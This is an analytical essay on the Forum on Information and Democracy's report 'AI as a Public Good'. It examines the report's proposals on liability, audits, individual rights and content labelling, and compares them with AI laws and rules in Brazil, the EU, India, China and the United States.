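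The Future of Free Speech's *Preventing Torrents of Hate or Stifling Free Expression Online* (2024) reports that between 87.5% and 99.7% of the deleted comments it examined on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden were lawful. The sample covered 60 of the largest pages and channels, according to Tech Policy Press' *Most comments deleted from social media platforms in Germany, France and Sweden*. The share was highest in Germany, whose NetzDG law threatened platforms with heavy fines, and The Future of Free Speech suggests that this "could reflect" the law. These are the most striking numbers but the least useful for judging the effect of liability, because platforms and page owners also delete lawful comments that break house rules, so a high share would be normal even without liability. The figures also do not show how many lawful comments stayed up.

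The rapporteurs heard this concern directly from Jacob Mchangama, who leads The Future of Free Speech, when they interviewed him. To address it, they propose that a platform that follows the required procedures should have a defence even if it misses an illegal post. This is an improvement on a rule that makes the platform liable for each post it fails to remove. But the defence works only if the platform can predict what a court will accept, and words such as "comprehensive" and "state-of-the-art" make that difficult. Deleting a doubtful recording may still be cheaper than defending the whole moderation system in court.

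The rapporteurs also list censorship among the harms of moderation systems and would make companies liable for failing to offer a proper appeal. But many people never appeal. In a survey of 1,296 people by Jon Penney, only 34% said they would challenge a takedown they thought mistaken. Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a promising remedy in an experiment. Users paid a deposit to take a dispute to an independent body. If they won, they got the deposit back and the platform paid the cost. More cases ended with the right decision. The Forum could add this to its scheme without giving up the presumption.

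The rule on notices to generative AI companies needs more revision because it allows no exemptions. If a comedian used the same voice tool for an obvious parody, the candidate's party could send a notice alleging defamation, and the company's safest response would be to block the candidate's voice altogether. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society acknowledges that most of the evidence on excessive removal comes from researchers and advocates who care about free expression. Failures to remove illegal content have received less study. Even so, a rule that punishes companies only for failing to act is likely to make them block too much.

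### Individual rights and the path of a complaint

The rapporteurs want the law to give individuals four rights concerning AI decisions and outputs:

- **To be informed** when a system makes a decision that affects them or creates an output about them.
- **To receive an explanation** that is technically accurate and understandable, including the data and criteria behind a decision.
- **To challenge the result** and get a prompt review by a human.
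- **Not to suffer discrimination**, for example because of race, religion or language.

These rights are easier to apply to automated decisions than to generated content. If a platform's software deletes a journalist's post, the platform knows whom to notify and can explain which rule it applied. The company behind a voice-cloning tool may not know whose voice a customer has uploaded. Taken literally, the right to be informed would require a chatbot company to contact everyone its chatbot mentioned. The right to non-discrimination is easier to apply to chatbots. An obvious test case would be a chatbot that answers voting questions less accurately in Spanish than in English.

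The candidate would first complain through a procedure that the voice company or platform must provide. The company or platform would have to publish its timeframes and criteria, give reasons for its decisions and prioritise possible human rights abuses. Media organisations and human rights groups would get a special channel, partly because chatbots sometimes attribute invented stories to real newspapers. The candidate would not qualify for that channel, even though the vote is only two days away. "AI as a Public Good" requires "rapid response" protocols but sets no fixed deadline, so the decision could come after the vote.

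If the company rejected the complaint, the complainant could go to court or to an AI ombudsman, an official who would look for an amicable settlement. If that failed, the ombudsman could take the case to court and represent her. Other people with similar complaints could join a collective claim, and the state would provide free legal aid. A company that did not pay court-ordered compensation would face fines.

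The ombudsman is probably the most useful of these proposals for an ordinary voter, who is unlikely to sue a technology company alone. But the roles of mediator and litigator conflict, because a company is unlikely to speak openly to a mediator who may soon appear in court for the other side. Separate staff for each role would reduce the problem, although a small state might not have enough people.

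### Checks before and after release

Compensation comes too late to correct an election, so the rapporteurs also want companies to assess "systemic" risks before releasing an AI system. These are risks to the information space as a whole: the spread of illegal content, threats to fundamental rights, and damage to democratic processes. The rapporteurs list 13 potential harms, from copyright violations to harassment, and 12 factors for judging their likelihood and severity. The factors include the number of users, how easily bad actors can get access, how far the system can act on its own, and its past record.

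A regulator would then use these factors to put each system in a risk class. A table in the report compares five kinds of system on the three systemic risks, but the answer in all 15 cells is yes, in three of them because of microtargeting. The classification would therefore depend almost entirely on the 12 factors, to which the rapporteurs assign no weights or thresholds.

| Risk class | Before release | After release |
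| --- | --- | --- |
| Low | The company checks its own compliance | No mandatory external audit |
| Medium | An accredited independent body also checks | External audit every one to five years |
| High | As for medium risk, or a state licence instead of the independent check | External audit every year |

The voice tool would probably count as medium or high risk, because anyone can use it and it is attractive to impostors. An independent assessor could test whether the tool blocks attempts to clone several politicians' voices. After release, the company would have to keep testing it, respond to user reports and update the risk assessment.

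Such tests would be valuable, but the rapporteurs concede that there is no agreement yet on what an AI audit should cover. The company could also use a favourable audit in court as evidence that it had taken proper care. An auditor chosen and paid by the company might be lenient, which would weaken the voter's claim. The rapporteurs would require auditors to hold official certification and disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, but disclosure helps only if the regulator acts on it.

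The regulator could be a new authority or an existing one, such as a data protection office. It would have full access to algorithms and training data, and it could impose fines or take a system off the market. It would also keep a public register of systems, receive incident reports and accredit the independent assessors. Companies with high-risk systems would pay a supervisory fee. The rapporteurs leave licensing optional because it can favour large corporations and invite corruption where the rule of law is weak.

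### Outside scrutiny

A regulator sees mostly what companies show it, so the rapporteurs want outsiders to have access to AI systems too. An independent body would vet researchers, who must belong to a non-profit institution, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their findings for free. Approved researchers could inspect the training data and compare a model before and after fine-tuning. Companies would also have to provide an "accountability sandbox", in which researchers, civil society groups and regulators could feed test cases into a system without seeing its code.

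The boldest proposal would require companies to let vetted researchers run experiments on their systems. The rapporteurs knew of no jurisdiction that had such a rule in early 2024. Researchers could show the cloned recording to some users with a warning and to others without one, then compare how many believed it. This test would mislead some people about an election, and the recommendations on experiments mention privacy and trade secrets but not consent or ethical review. Running the test after the vote, or using an invented election, would avoid most of the danger.

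Employees may know things that no outside test would find. Suppose an engineer at the voice company knew that managers had switched off the consent check to attract customers. Her evidence could defeat the company's compliance defence. The report proposes letting whistleblowers sue over retaliation, banning confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and making it a crime to harass them. They would also have access to an anonymous reporting platform and specialised legal advice. Protection would extend to reporting conduct that is unethical but legal, like much of what Frances Haugen disclosed about Facebook. However, it would cover only current and former employees, which could leave out contractors who label data or test models.

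"AI as a Public Good" also calls on states to pay civil society organisations for their work on oversight, because small groups cannot sustain it for years without funding. This is fair, but some of the money would come from fines on AI companies, and the same organisations would be invited to join audits. An organisation that helps find violations should not have a financial interest in finding them. Ordinary public funding through an independent body would be safer.

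### The cost for small companies and small states

The rapporteurs acknowledge that strict rules can keep small companies out of the market and strengthen the largest ones. To limit this, they reserve the heaviest duties for the riskiest systems. They also exempt vetted public-interest research from independent checks and licensing. They do not estimate what these measures would cost.

Small developers can also build risky systems, however. If four people had built the voice tool, they might still need an independent assessment, yearly audits, a complaints service, a sandbox and enough records to defend themselves in court. A large company could spread these costs over millions of customers. Open-source developers would have the same duties "as far as is feasible", which gives a volunteer little certainty. The presumption against platforms has no exemption for small ones either, and Lawfare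 points out that start-ups cannot hire large numbers of moderators to avoid legal risk as Facebook and YouTube can. A small discussion forum might delete every doubtful recording instead. Shared testing facilities and a standard set of precautions that automatically satisfied the law would help, but "AI as a Public Good" proposes neither specifically for small firms.

The proposals do more for states with few regulators. Under the principle of "functional equivalence", countries can reach the same results through different institutions, so a government could give the work to an existing authority. Countries could recognise each other's test results, and a United Nations register would let a small regulator see how a system had performed elsewhere. The supervisory fee would bring in some money, though it may be hard to collect from a company with no local office.

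The proposed Global AI Forum would offer expertise to national authorities and courts, help align standards and watch for new risks. Civil society, journalists and researchers would take part on equal terms. It would begin as a place for dialogue and gradually develop a firmer structure, drawing on the example of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. However, the forum would have less leverage than ICANN. Internet companies need a common system of addresses, so they have a reason to cooperate with ICANN, but an AI company can release a model without a global forum's help.

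Even with this support, the full scheme requires a regulator, an ombudsman, accredited assessors, a body to vet researchers, a research institute and trained judges. The rapporteurs do not say which of these a poor country should establish first. Their proposals suggest that such a country could start by recognising assessments from abroad, letting an existing authority handle complaints, and leaving out licensing.

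## How the report was received and what governments have done

Three kinds of evidence could link "AI as a Public Good" to government action. The clearest is a government citing the report or adopting one of its proposals. Evidence is weaker when someone who worked on the report carries one of its ideas into law. The weakest is a law that contains a similar rule but has no other connection to the report. Such a similarity proves little here, because the rapporteurs took many of their ideas from laws that governments were already drafting.

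There is no known case of a government officially using the report, or of a personal link between the report and a law. The laws discussed below only resemble what the report recommends, and some of the closest matches are older than it.

### The launch

The Forum on Information and Democracy presented the report on 28 February 2024 at simultaneous events in five cities. According to the Forum's annual report, *2024, l'année de l'intégrité de l'information* (2025), each event had its own audience. The main one was at Sciences Po in Paris. The Florence event focused on research, the Cape Town event on South Africa, and the Berkeley event on technology experts. The Brasília event was for Brazilian policymakers, at the institute where Laura Schertel Mendes, the working group's co-chair, teaches law. Four of the five host institutions employed a member of the working group, so the launch mostly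 reached people through the group's network.

Over the rest of 2024 the Forum and local partners held events in Benin, Chile, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Lebanon and Senegal to adapt the recommendations to local conditions. At a seminar in Grand-Bassam, Ivorian civil society groups used the recommendations to set national priorities. This was a lot of work for a permanent staff of five or six, especially after the Forum's chair, Christophe Deloire, died in June. But the events mainly reached civil society groups, and the Forum names no law or government policy that came out of them.

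### Repetition without much debate

Most of the published responses repeat the Forum's summary. Media Rights Agenda's *Forum Issues Policy Framework for Ensuring Democratic Control of AI* gives the main recommendations and quotes the foreword at length, without criticism. The Living Library, a website that collects work on governance, reprinted the list of recommendations. Cnam, the French institution where working group member Suzanne Vergnolle holds a chair, published a notice titled *New report of the Forum on Information and Democracy*. Observacom, a Uruguayan group that works with the Forum, republished the full text, and RECEF, a network of French-speaking election bodies, hosts the French edition.

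The most substantial endorsement came from Reporters Without Borders (RSF). Its *L'IA et le droit à l'information* (2024) makes seven recommendations and lists "AI as a Public Good" as one of its sources. It repeats the three rights that the Forum wants for news organisations, but goes further than the Forum by calling for criminal penalties for people who intentionally publish harmful deepfakes and for governments to hold the pace of AI development to what regulators can supervise. RSF helped to found the Forum and contributed to the report, so its support is little evidence that the report persuaded anyone new.

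Five web searches in English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and one search of the preprint server arXiv, found no independent criticism of the report and only one academic paper that cites it. That paper, *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), is about collective control of AI. The searches did not cover newspaper archives, so they may have missed press coverage.

No response from an AI company turned up either. This is a little surprising, because the report proposes taxing these companies and putting the burden of proof on them in court. The most likely explanation is that companies save their lobbying for bills that a parliament might pass.

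### What the Partnership's governments have said

The Forum's annual report lists three official texts that welcomed its work: a declaration from the 2024 summit of French-speaking countries, a joint statement by Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, and the United Nations' Global Digital Compact. It doesn't list any of them as an endorsement of "AI as a Public Good". The Forum says that the Compact took up some of its recommendations, but it had worked with partners in Chile and South Africa to write a separate set for the Compact negotiations. Any influence the Forum had on the Compact probably came mostly from that set.

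The report's best opportunity for official use came on 29 April 2026, when Ukraine and Luxembourg chaired a closed meeting of the International Partnership for Information and Democracy. According to the summary, the Forum on Information and Democracy's *Workstream on Safeguarding Access to Reliable Information in the Age of AI* (2026), the Forum's policy director, Katharina Zuegel, presented the 2024 report and said its recommendations were still relevant. She covered the rights of news organisations, liability, certification, a supervisory authority and the tax on AI companies. The summary does not record any government adopting a proposal or promising to.

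The officials present mostly talked about things other than the report. A Lithuanian diplomat said that the findings of a newer background paper matched his country's experience. Luxembourg's ambassador for digital affairs, Luc Dockendorf, praised the same paper and later warned that regulation "on paper" would not stop criminals, dominant technology firms or authoritarian governments. Ganna Krasnostup of Ukraine's culture ministry came closest to the report's language when she said that states must treat information as a public good. That position is easier to defend than calling AI a public good, as the report's title does.

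One project described at the meeting has a possible link to the report through Syed Nazakat, a member of the working group. He runs DataLEADS, an Indian media organisation that is developing deepfake detection software with two Indian technical institutes and support from the country's IT ministry. The rapporteurs also wanted better detection. But the project is not a law, and DataLEADS already had a reason to build the software because it tracks AI-generated disinformation in India.

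### Brazil's AI bill

Brazil's AI bill came before the report, so the report could not have prompted it, although Brazil looks like the strongest case for influence because of Schertel Mendes's connection to both. She was rapporteur of the commission of jurists that advised the Senate on AI, and in the foreword to the French edition, *L'IA comme bien public* (2024), she describes how that work produced a bill. The commission finished in December 2022, and the Senate's president introduced Bill 2338/2023 in May 2023, more than four months before the Forum's working group started. The report's introduction also cites the bill as an example of existing efforts to regulate AI.

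The official texts of the bill show how its provisions changed.

| | "AI as a Public Good", February 2024 | Bill as introduced, May 2023 | Text passed by the Senate, December 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Individual rights | Information, explanation, challenge with human review, non-discrimination | The same, plus privacy | Information, privacy and non-discrimination for all systems; explanation, challenge and human review for high-risk ones |
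| Liability | Mostly fault-based, but the company must prove that it met its duties | Strict for high-risk systems; fault presumed for the others | Existing civil and consumer law; judges shift the burden of proof if the victim is at a disadvantage or the system makes proof too hard |
| Use of journalism | Rights to know, opt out and receive fair compensation | No payment; an exception for text and data mining by some institutions, including news organisations | Developers disclose the protected works they use; owners can refuse, and commercial use requires payment |

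The four rights and the reversed burden of proof appeared in the Brazilian bill before they appeared in the Forum's report. Any influence on these points would have run from Brazil to the Forum, most likely through Schertel Mendes. This is plausible but not established, because the European Union had been discussing similar rules since before 2023, and both the jurists and the rapporteurs knew that debate and could have drawn on it.

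After the report came out, the Senate moved away from the report's position on liability. The bill as introduced would have presumed that a company was at fault even when its system was not high-risk. Under the version that passed, a victim would have to show a judge why the burden of proof should shift to the company. A judge might still shift it for the voter who missed an election because of a cloned voice, since few voters could find out how a voice tool works, but she would have to make that case before the company had to prove anything.

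Payment for journalism is the one major point on which the report could have influenced the bill, because the Senate added payment after the bill's introduction and the final text includes all three rights the Forum wanted for news organisations. However, there is no evidence that the report did influence it. Musicians, writers and publishers had their own reasons to ask for payment, and they had far more influence in Brasília than a Paris-based organisation. The question of payment was still open in August 2026, when an advisory council of the Brazilian Congress held a debate on the bill. Senado Notícias' *Marco legal da IA deve proteger jornalismo e direitos autorais, aponta debate* (2026) reports that experts and government representatives told the council the law should protect journalism and copyright without blocking innovation. Senado Notícias' *Debate sobre IA discute regras sobre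 remuneração a produtores de conteúdo* (2026) describes payment to journalists and other producers as one of the issues discussed.

The bill differs most from the report in its treatment of social media. Shortly before the vote, senators removed platforms' recommender systems from the bill's list of high-risk systems. Recommender systems are central to the Forum's concerns, and many of the bill's strictest duties apply only to high-risk AI. Deputies could therefore pass the bill without enacting most of what the Forum proposes for social media feeds.

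On the evidence up to October 2026, the bill is not yet law. In June the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, said that the Chamber was still drafting its text and wanted an agreement with the Senate before a vote, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* names Aguinaldo Ribeiro as the deputy responsible for the draft. A month later the vote was postponed until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the bill was still before the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

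Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted binding rules on AI in elections on 27 February 2024. They require labels on AI-generated campaign material, restrict campaign chatbots and avatars, and ban deepfakes that help or harm a candidate. The fake recording of a candidate in the earlier example would therefore be illegal in Brazil, which would remove one of the main uncertainties in the Forum's liability scheme. The rules resemble the report's recommendations, but the court adopted them one day before the Forum published the report, so it is very unlikely to have influenced them.

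Brazil's experience also suggests that a labelling rule has limited effect on its own. At the April 2026 meeting of the Partnership, Liz Nóbrega of the research group Alafia Lab presented cases of political AI content that her project had found between December 2025 and February 2026. Only 27% carried a label, a watermark or any other sign that AI had been used. About a third of the posts came from political actors, including elected officials and party accounts, who should know election law. The cases date from months before the official campaign, when the court's rules may have covered fewer posts, and 55% circulated mainly as satire or humour. Even so, 27% is a poor result for a country that had had labelling rules for two years.

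### Marking duties in the European Union, India and China

The European Union's AI Act was almost finished when the Forum's report appeared. Member states had approved the final text on 2 February 2024. The rapporteurs cite the draft in footnotes to their own proposals on watermarks and chatbots, so here too, as far as can be traced, the law influenced the report rather than the reverse.

India, unlike China, belongs to the Partnership. All three laws require AI companies to mark their output, but the requirements for platforms differ greatly.

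| | What AI companies must do | What platforms must do | Starting date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "AI as a Public Good" | Watermark all synthetic content and support detection | Preserve marks, look for them and show users what they find | None: a proposal |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Mark output in a machine-readable form that makes it detectable as AI-made | No separate duty in this article | 2 August 2026 |
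| India's amended IT Rules | Label synthetic content and add lasting metadata where technically feasible | Large platforms must ask uploaders for a declaration, check it and display a label | 20 February 2026 |
| China's labelling measures | Add visible labels and a hidden one in the file's metadata | Check for the hidden label and warn users about confirmed or suspected AI content | 1 September 2025 |

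Article 50 also requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, though a lighter duty applies to art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest needs a disclosure unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The marking duty does not apply where AI only helps with standard editing or leaves the input substantially unchanged. This exemption is more sensible than the Forum's demand to watermark everything, because it would probably cover a photographer who removes a speck of dust from a genuine picture.

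Under the Act, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market until 2 February 2027 to comply with the machine-readable marking duty, while keeping the August date for new systems. It also began work on a voluntary code of practice. Under the first draft, published in December 2025, companies would combine signed metadata with an invisible watermark, because no single technique was considered good enough, and offer a free way to check content. The rapporteurs had recommended a similar combination, but many engineers had too.

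The EU has no equivalent of the Forum's proposed duty on platforms to look for the marks and show them. As RSF points out, the Commission's separate election guidelines ask the largest platforms and search engines to label deepfakes clearly. Guidelines are weaker than a statutory duty, however, so an image generator could mark an image correctly and voters could still see it without a label. Enforcement may also be uneven. Vergnolle told the April 2026 meeting that many member states had still not named the authorities they were supposed to designate by August 2025.

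RSF also complains that the Act does not treat AI systems used for information as high-risk. This is mostly right, although the high-risk category does include systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour. A general chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline would not normally count, because it isn't intended to influence how people vote.

India's rules come closer to what the rapporteurs wanted from platforms, but they also show why the rapporteurs worried about censorship. The amendment that introduced them also cut the time a platform has to remove material after a court or government order from 36 hours to three. A platform that fails to comply can lose its legal protection for what users post. The shorter deadline might stop a fake recording from spreading before an election, but it leaves too little time to find out whether an official is trying to suppress a real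 one.

China's rules for platforms are the closest match to the report's. If a platform finds no hidden label but detects other signs of AI, it must warn users that the content is suspected of being synthetic. This is very close to the Forum's proposed duty to use "the best means currently available". But the Forum, which was co-founded by a press-freedom group, is not a plausible source of China's internet rules, so even a fairly specific resemblance to the report is almost no evidence of its influence. A government that censors the press can also use the labelling duty as easily as a democracy can.

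### The failure of Europe's AI Liability Directive

The European Union has moved away from the Forum's position on liability. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. Under the proposal, if a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, a court could in some cases presume that the breach had caused the AI system's harmful output. Courts could also order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and would presume that a company that refused had breached its duties. The rapporteurs' rule on withheld documents is very similar, but their proposal to reverse the burden of proof goes further than the directive would have.

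Some campaigners thought the proposal was too weak. The Future of Life Institute, a group that works on the risks of AI, called for strict liability for general-purpose AI systems in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence* (Fernandez, 2023). The institute later paid for the Forum's follow-up study on certification. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October.

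The EU adopted a revised Product Liability Directive in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software as a product and makes producers liable for defects without proof of fault. This seems stricter than the Forum's proposal, but the directive covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss, not a missed vote or harm to a candidate's reputation. Europeans will therefore find it easier to win compensation when AI injures them than when it misleads them, which is the problem the Forum set out to solve.

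### The American agreement on outside auditors

In the United States, six companies have agreed to outside scrutiny without a law requiring it. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement puts into practice voluntary commitments the companies signed in September.

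This resembles the Forum's proposal only in having an outsider check the company. The Forum wants compulsory assessments and audits for riskier systems, backed by a regulator that can punish the company, while a voluntary commitment has no comparable penalty. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies must have hired their auditors a month before the minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027.

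The agreement has the advantage of speed. It went from signature to a deadline for auditors in about three months, whereas Brazil's bill has been in Congress since 2023. It also covers several of the companies whose chatbots gave American voters wrong answers before the midterms, but whether auditors will check for such errors depends on standards that do not exist yet. The agreement does not cover companies outside the six, such as a small seller of a voice-cloning tool, whereas the Forum's scheme would.
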